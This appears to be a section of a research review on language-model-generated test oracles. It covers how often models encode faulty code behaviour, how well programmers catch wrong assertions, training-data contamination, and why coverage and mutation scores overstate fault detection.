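| What the model saw | Compiled | Succeeded | Success among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prefix only | 49% | 41% | 83% |
| Prefix and faulty method | 59% | 40% | 68% |
| Prefix and faulty class | 76% | 54% | 70% |

The pattern in the last column mostly has a different cause from the earlier effect, though it looks similar. With the whole class in the prompt, only about 7% of the compiling answers accepted the faulty behaviour. Another 23% were false alarms, failing on the repaired program as well as the faulty one. Bodicoat and colleagues inspected a small sample by hand and report that StarCoder often added assertions about unrelated functions, and that GPT-4o-mini sometimes compared whole objects where the test needed only one value. The assertions that compile when the prompt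 contains no code may also belong to easier bugs, so the 83% is not a fair benchmark for the other two rows.

The models probably followed the faulty code so rarely here because the prefixes revealed the intended behavior. A developer had written each prefix to expose the bug in question. In the jsoup test, the prefix copies the list and then adds an attribute called "invalidAttribute" to the original. A reader can guess from that name that the copy should not accept the attribute. The study shows that a model can often finish a bug-revealing test once somebody has found the right input and chosen helpful names. Finding that input is much of the work, and the models didn't have to do it. The study also left out correct programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms on them.

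Written descriptions help even when they are poor. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated their test on one benchmark, using descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete. Models that saw only these weakened descriptions detected, on average, 11 to 14 points more faults than models given both the original description and the code.

In a small pilot study, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) went further and withheld the code. They took ten real bugs from a Java utility library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each. Five models received the requirement and the bare outline of a method, and had to write an oracle in Java. Ma and Eisty ran these oracles on a set of test cases and compared the verdicts with those of an oracle they had written.

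DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the researchers' oracle in 89% of cases, while Mistral-7B matched it in 66%. All five models handled a time zone bug perfectly but did badly on a bug that involved choosing a number type from a count of digits.

Four of the five models agreed with the researchers' oracle more often than with the program itself, by two or three points. Ma and Eisty take this as a sign that the models follow the specification, but the models couldn't have followed the program because they never saw it. Ma and Eisty also don't say whether they used the faulty or the repaired program in this comparison, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

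The requirements were also unusually helpful. The researchers wrote them after studying each repair, so every requirement covers the behaviour that had gone wrong, which a real requirements document often omits. Even so, the best model gave a wrong verdict in about one case in nine, a rate that would cause many false alarms in a large test suite.

These experiments suggest that a team looking for existing faults should give the model the comments, requirements and method signatures, but not the method bodies. The model needs the signatures to write tests that compile. Konstantinou and colleagues also let the models repair compilation errors, but not failing assertions. Withholding the method bodies takes more effort with a coding agent, which will probably read them if it can open any file.

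### When only passing tests survive

Most test generators work against this precaution because, like MutGen, they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given. In the basket example, MutGen's repair step would change a correct expectation of one item to two, even if the model had inferred what the code was meant to do.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measures the result in three large Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The researchers planted faults in 145 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project). They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to detect when given the correct code for comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It had up to six turns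 to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed.

| Behaviour of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the first row enforce the fault, and there are between 3.5 and 6.5 of them for every test that reveals it. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default values ended in an error. The model wrote a test that required the error, whereas a person would probably have asked why the default call didn't work.

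The rule about passing tests helped produce this ratio, so the ratio does not measure how well the model understood the intention. The revealing tests in the second row still failed after six turns. An ordinary generator would have discarded them, and the researchers kept them only for the study. Under this rule, a model generates regression oracles, as EvoSuite and Pynguin do.

The researchers then followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through later versions of the projects' code, applying the same fault to each version. After up to 49 more pull requests, between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others could no longer be followed because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven began to detect the fault. The projects' own tests caught it at some point in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

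These figures show that a wrong expectation does not correct itself, but they don't show how long real faults last. The researchers kept reinserting the fault, so nobody could repair it, whereas in practice a user might report it within a week. A developer who then correctly repaired `copy()` would see its test fail, because the test enforces the fault, and would have to work out whether the repair or the test was wrong.

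### Whether people can catch the wrong assertions

Defenders of generated tests can reply that a developer reviews them before they enter the suite. Fraser and Arcuri relied on this review when they designed EvoSuite to produce small suites. If reviewers reliably notice wrong expectations, it matters less whether the model followed the code rather than the intention.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, could judge model-written assertions. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about the result, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct and how confident they were. The experiment used 26 functions in total, with one correct and one incorrect assertion for each.

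The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they were mistaken. Those who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Neither general experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did better.

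The hardest case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it. The incorrect one kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1], and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, 20 of them wrong. Reviewers with these success rates would accept about 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall from 20% to about 15% among those accepted, but the reviewers would also reject about 21 correct ones.

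Plain-language explanations, which models readily supply, did not improve the programmers' accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, the programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

The experiment differs from ordinary test review in two ways, one suggesting that ordinary review is easier and the other that it is harder. The participants judged general statements about any result, like the axiomatic oracles earlier in this report. A concrete expectation, such as one item in a saved basket, is probably easier to check. Kaufman and colleagues also told them to assume that the code was correct. That assumption is wrong when a test enforces a fault, and a reviewer who compares the assertion with the code will find that they agree. In a smaller study in which ten programmers thought aloud, most began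 with the description or the explanation and then turned to the code, which at least gives them a chance to notice a conflict.

Having a second model review the assertions does not remove the problem. GPT-5-mini rejected about a third of the correct assertions when given them alongside faulty code, and those rejected assertions could have exposed the fault.

People might give better answers when asked whether a specific behaviour is intended than when asked to review assertions. At Meta, Becker and colleagues asked engineers whether they had intended a particular change in behaviour. The engineers were judging their own changes, so they knew the intention, and they had a concrete difference to look at. A shop owner who can't read Java could still say whether adding an item to the old basket should also add it to the saved one. None of these studies compares the two kinds of question, but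 asking about behaviour lets people supply the intention, which neither EvoSuite nor a model can get from the code.

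## Whether the results hold on unfamiliar and altered inputs

A model may write a good oracle either because it inferred the program's purpose or because it saw the program and its tests during training. Most of the experiments so far used public code, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a company with private code, where memorization does not help. EvoSuite and Randoop have no training data, so their results do not depend on whether a program is old or new.

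Some researchers gave models tests that developers wrote after the models' training ended. Others altered programs that the models probably knew, or changed the names and comments around the code. A model can do well on new code and still make mistakes when a name is misleading, so good results on one of these challenges don't guarantee good results on the others.

### Oracles newer than the models

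Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, searched 135 Java projects for tests that developers added between September 2024 and May 2025, after the training cut-off dates of the models being tested. These tests contained 13,866 assertions. For each assertion, the researchers gave a model the code before it and the source of every method the test calls, and asked for the missing line. The prompts contained no worked examples. The ten models were open-weight, came from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

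Only the tests in the paper's "unbiased" data are certain to be new. The researchers dated each test but not the code it exercises, so a model may well have been trained on the class under test, and perhaps on older tests for it.

The researchers first compared the answers with the developers' assertions as text, counting a match if either one contained the other. The two best models, both 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, matched about 29%, and the smallest models about 3%. At best, 27% of a model's answers were identical to the original. CEDAR scored far higher on older tests, at 76.55%, but it also had similar examples in its prompt. The researchers couldn't measure how much the age of the tests matters because they had no older tests from the same projects to run with the same models and prompts.

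The paper's best-known result is that generated oracles had a mutation score of 43%, close to the 45% for oracles written by people. The result comes from one model and 79 generated oracles in four projects. Of these, 32 did not compile and 8 failed. The researchers removed those 40 and measured the 39 that passed, which they had checked by hand and judged correct.

| Project | Generated | Passed | Score without oracles | Score with generated oracles | Score with developers' oracles |
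|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 6 | 5 | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| liqp | 5 | 3 | 7% | 38% | 42% |
| nfe | 60 | 27 | 45% | 79% | 61% |
| ladybug | 8 | 4 | 19% | 41% | 52% |
| Average | | | 19% | 43% | 45% |

The near tie depends on nfe, the only project where the generated oracles beat the developers' own. In the other three projects, the generated oracles average 31% and the developers' average 40%. The 31% is still much higher than the 10% that the same tests score without assertions, but it is based on only 12 oracles.

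The task was also easier than writing a test from scratch, because a developer had already chosen the inputs and the prompt included any earlier assertions from the same test. More than a third of the tests had four or more assertions, and the researchers noticed that models could continue a pattern from the earlier ones. Where a developer had compared a result with a long literal string, the model tended to write a correct but weaker assertion.

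Molinelli and colleagues compared the models with people, not with a hand-built tool. In *Test Wars*, Abdullin and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two hand-built tools, EvoSuite and Kex, on bugs from 2023. GPT-4o reproduced none of the bugs. Abdullin and colleagues concede that the projects were available for training, although the collection of bugs appeared later. Any contamination would have helped GPT-4o, so it can't explain why GPT-4o reproduced fewer bugs than EvoSuite and Kex.

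### How much leaked tests help

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure contamination directly in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*. They took Python functions with many branches from The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and searched it for tests that mention each function by name. The 3,909 functions for which they found no such tests became the clean set. The mixed set contains all 18,169 functions, including those whose tests a model may have seen. Twelve open models, the largest with 33 billion parameters, then wrote five tests per function.

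| Average over twelve models | Clean set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests, according to the abstract | 41.3% | 47.1% |
| Correct tests, according to the results table | 12.6% | 44.5% |
| Line coverage | 45.1% | 55.1% |
| Branch coverage | 30.2% | 40.1% |
| Mutation score | 40.2% | 50.8% |

The two versions of the accuracy figures contradict each other, with one giving a gap of 6 percentage points and the other a gap of 32. For the mutation scores, Huang and colleagues saved time by calculating the mixed set's score on a sample of all 3,909 clean functions and 1,000 others. If every function counts equally, those 1,000 must have averaged about 92% to bring the whole sample to 50.8%. The same calculation for a single test by one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, gives an impossible 161%, so either the sample or the scores must differ from the description.

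The coverage figures are more consistent. Because more than a fifth of the mixed set is clean, the functions with leaked tests must have had branch coverage of about 43%, nearly 13 percentage points above that of the clean ones. The gap remained when the researchers compared functions of similar complexity.

They argue that leaked tests are the only difference between the two groups, so memory must explain the gap. But people choose which functions to test. Functions with public tests are probably easier to call and better written than untested ones, which would also make them easier for a model to test. The 13-point gap is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what the leaked tests contributed. The clean set doesn't show how models handle unfamiliar code either, since all its functions come from a public collection that developers use to train code models.

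Other studies have found less evidence of memorization. *EvoOtter* (2026) presents a system that takes a bug report and writes a test that fails until the bug is fixed. Its researchers split issues from January 2025 to March 2026 into those from before and after the release of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system succeeded on 74 of the 162 older issues (45.7%) and did no worse on the newer ones. The researchers warn that the newer issues may have been easier. Training also ends before a model's release, so some of the "older" issues must have been new to the model, which makes any effect of memorization harder to detect.

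Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested for memorisation without relying on dates. They altered a model's input in small steps that a person would ignore and recorded the largest drop in performance between one step and the next. A large drop suggests memorisation, because a model that has learned a general skill should get worse gradually. Across eight open code models, test generation scored between 0.4 and 0.7 on this scale, compared with less than 0.3 for summarising code. The bug collection Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, lower than other bug-repair collections.

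That is mildly reassuring about the comparison by Chang and colleagues, in which two model-based tools detected more Defects4J bugs than EvoSuite. But the measure is indirect. Djiré and colleagues accept that a large drop can also mean that a model has too little knowledge of a problem. A small drop can also mean that a model did badly from the start and had little room to get worse. The eight models were also much smaller than DeepSeek V3, which Chang and colleagues used.

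Testing on new code has become harder as developers train models on more recent data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the latest cut-off dates are in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of tasks that such a model can't have seen. Some models have more than one cut-off. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data end in September 2025, but its later training data run to May 2026. The 13,866 oracles that were new to the models of 2025 are no longer new to a model trained this year. The review also found no stated cut-off for models from four developers, including Qwen, whose models did best in the oracle study.

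Testing on private code avoids the problem of dates. Meta's trials used its own apps, whose code is not public, and engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. Unless Meta trained its model on that code, memorization can't explain the result, although the trials included no public code for comparison.

### Familiar programs with a changed line

Old code can still make a fresh test if somebody alters it. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, did this with eight models and 22,374 variants of programs from Project CodeNet, a public collection of short solutions to programming problems. The experiment had three steps:

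1. A model wrote a test suite for a Java or Python program. The researchers kept the program only if every test passed, and continued until they had 100 programs for each model in each language.
2. They applied 14 kinds of change, one at a time. Five altered what the program does, for example by replacing `a + b` with `a - b`. The other nine altered only its form, for example by adding an empty loop, renaming a variable misleadingly or inserting a false comment.
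3. In a new session, the model received the changed program, without being told of any change, and wrote a new suite. The prompt asked for passing tests with high coverage, based entirely on the code shown.

One of the programs reads *n* strings and counts how many are different. The researchers changed its loop from `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so that it ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 then wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but the changed program prints 9.

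| Average over eight models | Original program | Changed behaviour | Changed form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that pass | 100% | 66.5% | 78.9% |
| Line coverage | 79.3% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| Branch coverage | 76.1% | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| Tests per program | 13.2 | 13.9 | 12.1 |

GPT-5 Mini did best, with 82.9% of its tests passing after changes in behaviour and 90.9% after changes in form. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate also dropped by only about ten points when the form changed. The pass rate of Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, fell to 40.7% after changes in behaviour and 55.9% after changes in form. GPT-5.2 had the highest line coverage on the original programs, but its pass rate fell to 56.2% when the behaviour changed.

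Among the changes in behaviour, shifting a loop's limit reduced line coverage the least, to 73.4%. Among the changes in form, adding a parameter that the function never uses was the most disruptive. The models then wrote an average of only 8.1 tests, and line coverage fell to 65.7%. The 78.9% average includes harmless edits, such as an empty `else`, as well as misleading names and comments, so it doesn't measure how easily false information misleads a model.

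Haroon and colleagues then ran the failing tests on the original programs. Of the 23,977 tests that failed after a change in behaviour, 23,737 (99%) passed on the original while executing the part of the code that the change affected. They conclude that the models reproduced patterns from training rather than reasoning about the code they were given.

### Why the drop is hard to interpret

The experiment lacks a control in which the models write new tests for the unchanged programs. The original pass rate is 100% only because the researchers discarded every program with a failing test. A model's output varies between attempts, so new tests for the same programs would sometimes fail, and the average pass rate would fall below 100% without any change to the code.

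The number of discarded programs suggests this could matter a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 180 Java programs to reach 100 with fully passing suites. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 323 in Java and 2,155 in Python, where its success rate was below 5%. When a model succeeds so rarely, some of its successes are probably luck and may not be repeatable.

The 21-point drop after changes in form thus mixes the effect of the changes with the effect of a second attempt. The same problem affects the finding that only 18% of the new tests covered the same lines as the old ones, since nobody knows how many would have matched in a second attempt at an unchanged program. Comparing the two kinds of change is safer, because both involved new attempts at programs selected in the same way. The drop was about 12 points larger after changes in behaviour than after changes in form.

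The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The researchers counted 119,163 tests written after changes in behaviour, of which 23,977 failed. That is a pass rate of 80%, but the reported average is 66.5%. The average may give every program equal weight regardless of how many tests it has, or count some unusable suites as zero, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The 21% failure rate after changes in form is hard to reconcile with the results for changes in behaviour. A program that behaves exactly as before should fail the same tests as the original, apart from tests that call a function whose parameters have changed. Most of the 21% should therefore be ordinary mistakes that would also fail on the original, and such mistakes should be about as common when the behaviour changes. Yet only 240 of those 119,163 tests, or 0.2%, failed to meet the researchers' two conditions of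 passing on the original and running the changed code. One of the figures must reflect something other than wrong expectations.

Even if the 99% figure is right, it doesn't prove that the models remembered the original programs. Anyone reading a program that asks for *n* strings and then loops over its input would expect it to count all *n*, and a model could make the same guess about a program it had never seen. The researchers would have to make the same changes to programs written after the models were trained to tell memory from a reasonable guess, and they did not.

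*When Names Disappear* (2025) provides more direct evidence of memorization. It asked models to predict what a program returns. After the researchers changed the inputs, some models occasionally gave outputs that were correct only for the original inputs. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did this most. These answers are difficult to explain as guesses about the program's purpose.

Haroon and colleagues did not run EvoSuite or Pynguin. Both tools run the program before they write an assertion, so they would probably record the answer 9, and nearly all their tests would pass. Comments would not affect their output. On this measure, the hand-built tools have a clear advantage, and a coding agent that runs its tests and corrects them could gain much of it.

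### Names, comments and layout

Konstantinou and colleagues showed that models judge assertions less accurately when names carry no meaning. *When Names Disappear* found the same when models predict a program's output. Renaming doesn't change what a program computes, but it lowered the accuracy of nearly all the models by more than ten points.

A misleading name supplies false information instead of just removing information as a meaningless name does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that a drop in performance does not by itself show that a name misled a model, which might have made unrelated mistakes because the code was unusual. Evidence that the name misled it would be answers that shift toward what the name suggests. If a variable that counts items is named `sum`, a misled model should write assertions about a total. The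 pass rates and coverage that Haroon and colleagues report don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Some changes of wording have little effect. Abdullin and colleagues translated the classes in their study into Spanish and saw no significant change in GPT-4o's results, possibly because translation keeps the meaning of names. Comments were correlated with lower coverage and Javadoc with higher coverage, but both correlations were too weak to mean much.

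A system can also score well without using the documentation. In *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026) studied three systems that predict whether a Java test should expect an exception. They deleted the `@throws` and `@exception` tags, which state when a method must throw an exception, and ran the systems again. Accuracy fell by at most 0.54 percentage points, even among methods that had such tags. The systems use fine-tuned models, so the results may not apply to prompting.

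The most influential parts of the input were then replaced one at a time until the prediction changed. For TOGLL, the smaller of the two generative systems, three or four replacements were often enough, and the decisive ones mostly involved layout, such as line breaks. Many of the tests came from EvoSuite, which follows fixed templates, so TOGLL may have been able to infer the answer from the layout. But it also scored 100% on tests written by developers. This measure covers only tests that should expect an exception, so a system that always predicted an exception would also score 100%.

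### Rewording the documentation

The models were more fragile than the hand-built tools in these experiments, but the reverse is true when documentation is reworded. In the study that introduced Tratto, Molinelli and colleagues took 55 oracles that Tratto, GPT-4o and Jdoctor had all derived correctly from Javadoc tags. They used ChatGPT to rewrite each tag in four ways, giving 220 new versions, and checked by hand which oracles each tool still got right.

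One original tag described a parameter as "the object to convert, must not be null". A version with synonyms read "the item to transform, should not be null". Another moved the condition to the front, and a third contained misspellings such as "musn't be nul". The least explicit version read only "an element to be used, should be valid".

| Change to the tag (55 of each) | GPT-4o | Tratto | Jdoctor |
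|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or rephrasing | 52 | 53 | 16 |
| Different order | 54 | 54 | 29 |
| Typos and bad grammar | 53 | 54 | 4 |
| Less explicit | 49 | 34 | 0 |
| Total correct, of 220 | 208 (95%) | 195 (89%) | 49 (22%) |

Jdoctor failed on more than two-thirds of its oracles when words in the comments were replaced with synonyms, and on nearly all of them when typos were added. The experiment included only oracles that Jdoctor had originally got right, so the failures weren't due to choosing comments it couldn't handle. Comments in real projects also contain typos and odd phrasing.

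Jdoctor got only 58 oracles right in the main comparison, most of them in two projects, so the 55 oracles in this experiment are a narrow set and fairly easy for the other tools. ChatGPT reworded comments both for this experiment and for Tratto's training data, so Tratto had already been trained on that style, which may have helped it.

The less explicit versions need separate treatment because the correct output is unclear. The phrase "should be valid" doesn't state that an object must not be null, so when GPT-4o still produced that oracle, it must have relied on something else, such as the method's signature or a general tendency to require non-null arguments. That tendency had caused an error in the main comparison, where GPT-4o made up such a rule for `printHeaders`. The main comparison rewarded a tool for producing nothing when the documentation gave no basis for an oracle. By that standard,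 Jdoctor's lack of output for a vague tag could count as correct.

With the less explicit versions excluded, Tratto kept 98% of its oracles, GPT-4o 96% and Jdoctor 30%. The case against fixed rules remains strong, but the gap between GPT-4o and Tratto shrinks to two percentage points. All the reworded tags were still true, so the experiment measures how well the tools tolerate clumsy writing but doesn't test how they would handle false comments.

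### When a failing test is the right one

Suppose the online shop decides that an order must exceed 50 euros to qualify for free delivery. A programmer changes `>=` to `>`, and a test that checks for free delivery at exactly 50 euros is now out of date. If the programmer had made the same edit by accident, the test would be right and the code wrong. The code is identical in both cases, so a model can't determine from it whether the edit was intended.

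Haroon and colleagues treat every change as a new requirement, and count a test as a failure if it expects the old behaviour. Yet mutation tools also swap operators and shorten loops to imitate programming mistakes. If we regard the changes as faults, about 20% of the tests behaved as good tests should, passing on the correct program and failing on the faulty one. A score based on passing tests penalises the model for these tests and, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* points out, rewards it for tests with wrong expectations, because they pass on the faulty code.

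The 20% figure is compatible with the evidence that models copy faults, because the same model can resist some changes to a program and follow others. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), for example, describes models that take a bug for intended behaviour and write tests that require it. Haroon and colleagues don't report how many of the passing tests would have failed on the original program, so we can't tell how often the models followed the change instead of resisting it.

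The kind of fault may also matter. Konstantinou and colleagues used the models' own hard-to-detect mistakes, which are less conspicuous than a loop that skips the last item in an otherwise ordinary program. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of fault with the same models and prompts.

Haroon and colleagues gave their models no requirements, so the score depended on whether the models treated each change to a program as deliberate. A fairer experiment would give the model each changed program twice, once with a description of the old behaviour and once with a description of the new. A model that follows the description should write tests that fail in the first case and pass in the second.

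Running the tests does not resolve the conflict either, because an agent that changes its expected value from 10 to the printed 9 may be deleting evidence of a mistake. The agent would do better to keep both values and ask someone which is right.

*CASCADE* (2026) uses generated tests to find places where code and documentation disagree. In its example, a search should ignore case according to the documentation, but the code doesn't do this. Asking a model directly whether the two agree is unreliable because a slight change to the question can change the answer, whereas anyone can reproduce a test's result by running it. The developer still has to decide whether to correct the code or the documentation, because the disagreement doesn't show which is out of date.

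## Whether coverage and mutation scores show that tests find faults

Most of the results that favour prompting are coverage or mutation scores. Codex beat Randoop on line coverage, and Kammler and Sobania's model-written suites beat Pynguin's on both coverage and mutation score. Researchers like these scores because a tool can compute them for any program, while a collection of real bugs takes a lot of work to assemble. But a suite can score well without finding any faults. In *Test Wars*, TestSpark had the highest median mutation score of the three tools but reproduced none of the 136 bugs.

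### A perfect score with the fault still there

Suppose the online shop accepts vouchers:

```java
/** Returns the total after a voucher, never below 0.
 *  Each voucher works only once. */
int redeem(Voucher v) {
    if (v.value > total)
        return 0;
    return total - v.value;
}
```

The programmer forgot the second rule, so a customer can use the same voucher repeatedly. A test suite that applies a 10-euro voucher and then a different 80-euro voucher to a 50-euro basket runs all three lines and takes both branches, so its coverage is 100%. But if the suite has no assertions, it passes no matter what the method returns.

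A mutation tool might change `>` to `<`, `-` to `+`, or `return 0` to `return 1`. With two added assertions that require results of 40 and 0, the suite fails on all three mutants, so its mutation score is 100%. It still passes on the faulty method because no test uses a voucher twice. The method doesn't check whether a voucher has been used, so a mutation tool has no such check to change.

Adding mutants to the prompt, as MutGen does, helps with missing assertions, but not with a missing requirement, which appears only in the comment.

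### Documented behaviour without a test

The same thing happens in well-tested libraries. According to its documentation, `emptyArray()`, a method in Apache Commons Lang, returns the same empty array on every call. As Paul and Holmes (2026) point out in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, the library's only test of the method checks that the array is empty. This test achieves 100% coverage of the method, but no test would fail if somebody changed the method to create a new array each time.

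To find out how often tests miss behaviours that users would expect, Paul and Holmes had a language model read the comments and code of 8,922 methods in ten Java libraries and list those behaviours. The model listed 20,729, compared them with the libraries' own tests, and flagged 5,083 as untested. From samples checked by hand, Paul and Holmes estimate that about 71% of the flagged behaviours were really untested, which means that at least 17.5% of all the listed behaviours had no test.

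Generated suites left more gaps. On four of the libraries, the estimate was 20.6% for EvoSuite and 27.1% for ASTER, a generator that uses a language model. The figures are only roughly comparable, since they cover 1,787 methods for EvoSuite and 778 for ASTER, and both use the 71% correction from human-written tests.

Of the methods with full line coverage, 38.2% had at least one untested behaviour, as did 29.6% of those with a perfect mutation score. These figures appear to include false alarms, so the true shares are probably lower. Across all methods, line coverage explained less than 1% of the variation in how many behaviours the tests checked, partly because 92% of the methods had coverage above 90%, so coverage varied little. Mutation score was a better but still poor guide, explaining 16% of the variation.

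Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, looked for a pattern in what models leave out of tests. Four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions under four prompting strategies. This produced 14,320 test files, of which 72% were usable. The tests used null in only 34.8% of cases where a parameter could be null. They used negative numbers in 23.8% of cases and empty strings or collections in 38.8%, but true and false in more than 93%.

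The generated tests also rarely checked error handling. When the researchers emptied a `catch` block, which runs after an exception, the tests detected the change in only about one case in ten. Another 623 test files failed because an assertion contradicted the reference program. Coverage would not have revealed all of these problems, because a coverage tool still counts the lines that a test runs before it fails.

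Not every missing null test is a weakness. Shi and colleagues derived most of the inputs from parameter types, so they count a function as poorly tested even if its callers never pass null. The result for `catch` blocks is clearer evidence of weak testing, because a programmer wrote each block for a case they expected to occur.

### What inflated TOGA's bug count

Counts of real bugs, an alternative to coverage and mutation scores, can also mislead. *TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) presented a trained oracle generator that adds oracles to EvoSuite's test prefixes. One model reads the prefix and the method's signature and comment, and predicts whether the call should throw an exception. If it predicts no exception, a program lists possible assertions, using common constants and values from the prefix. A second model picks the most likely assertion, or none.

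TOGA doesn't need the method's body, so errors in the code need not carry over into its assertions. One real bug in a Java charting library made a collection report one item after a test had added an item and removed it. EvoSuite recorded 1 as the correct count, but TOGA's assertion required 0 and exposed the bug. Of the 835 bugs in Defects4J, Randoop found 20 and TOGA found 57, including 30 that no other tool in the comparison found.

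Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* and found the same 57 bugs. But for 38 of them, the test prefix crashed with an exception on the faulty program. Java's test framework reports such crashes on its own, so an implicit oracle would have been enough. Only the other 19 needed an oracle written by TOGA.

TOGA may deserve some credit for the 38, because it had to judge that each exception was unwanted. Some exceptions are correct behaviour, so a tool that treated them all as bugs would raise false alarms. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, tested this by comparing TOGA with a baseline that treats every exception as a bug.

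They also corrected a more serious flaw. Dinella and colleagues had generated the prefixes by running EvoSuite on the repaired programs, which nobody has while looking for a bug. EvoSuite tries to cover the branches in the code it receives, and a repair often adds one. For example, a repaired `redeem()` would contain a branch for used vouchers that the faulty version lacks, so EvoSuite would search for a test that uses a voucher twice.

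Liu and colleagues ran EvoSuite ten times per bug on each version. These are the averages:

| Oracle and source of the prefixes | Bugs found | Failing tests that reveal a bug |
|---|---|---|
| TOGA, repaired program | 104.2 | 1.13% |
| TOGA, faulty program | 64.4 | 0.38% |
| Every exception is a bug, faulty program | 44.4 | 0.77% |

Using the repaired programs inflated the count by 62%. The realistic figure of 64.4 is still higher than the 57 in the original paper, so the published number was not too high. Liu and colleagues suspect different hardware led to better prefixes, and they had also fixed a filter that discarded usable tests.

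The last column matters more to a developer. With prefixes from the faulty program, TOGA produced about 260 false alarms for every test that revealed a bug. It found 20 more bugs than the simple baseline but raised almost 20,000 more false alarms. Dinella and colleagues had reported a false positive rate of 25%, which sounds far better because it compares false alarms with tests that correctly pass. Developers don't have to investigate passing tests, so this rate is a poor measure of their workload.

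In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues ran TOGA on 25 Java projects. About 47% of its assertions were wrong, and in half of those TOGA had guessed 0 or 1 as the expected value. The researchers then tested the correct assertions on 51,385 mutants. TOGA's assertions detected 6,893 mutants that the prefixes alone had missed, while EvoSuite's assertions for the same prefixes detected 9,814. EvoSuite's assertions missed only 105 of the mutants that TOGA's detected.

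As in the experiment with Tratto, testing on mutants favours EvoSuite's regression oracles, whereas TOGA is meant to find faults already in the program. TOGA's high rate of wrong assertions is a stronger argument against it than the mutant results.

Accuracy can also hide weak fault finding. SEER is a model trained to predict whether a test should pass or fail, without writing an assertion. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic, 2026) evaluated it on projects outside its training data. SEER was right 86.72% of the time but identified only 2.95% of the failing cases. Just 9.1% of the cases were failures, so always predicting "pass" would have been more accurate, at 90.9%. The paper's own model identified 23% of the failures, but five out of six of its failure predictions were wrong.

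### Hard faults in model-written code

The bugs in Defects4J are mistakes that people made. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined mistakes made by models, in three steps:

1. Five models, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 solutions to exercises from four Python benchmarks. Some of the prompts were deliberately vague or incomplete. Of the solutions, 73,785 behaved differently from the reference program.
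2. The researchers dropped every fault that more than a quarter of their tests exposed, which removed 59% of them. They then kept only the hardest fault for each exercise and model, leaving 6,066.
3. They had tests generated by a plain prompt and drew suites from them at random, keeping a test only if it raised the score. Each suite ended with the same statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score as the full pool of tests.

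On average, the suites triggered 32.9% of the faults when built for statement coverage, 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score. But they detected only 1% to 2%. For nearly all the other triggered faults, the program behaved wrongly during a test, but the test's oracle accepted the result.

Mutation score was therefore no better a guide than statement coverage, although it takes much longer to compute. The pool of tests limited all three, since even the whole pool triggered only 32% to 62% of the faults, depending on the benchmark.

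Next, the researchers tried to correct the oracles by having a model write new assertions for the tests that triggered a fault. The model worked from the exercise description without seeing the faulty code. For the suites built for mutation score, this raised the average detection rate from 1.8% to 8.5%. Hamidi and colleagues' conclusion that corrected suites detect at most about 30% of the faults describes the best of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, which reached 28.6%. Most of the others stayed below 11%.

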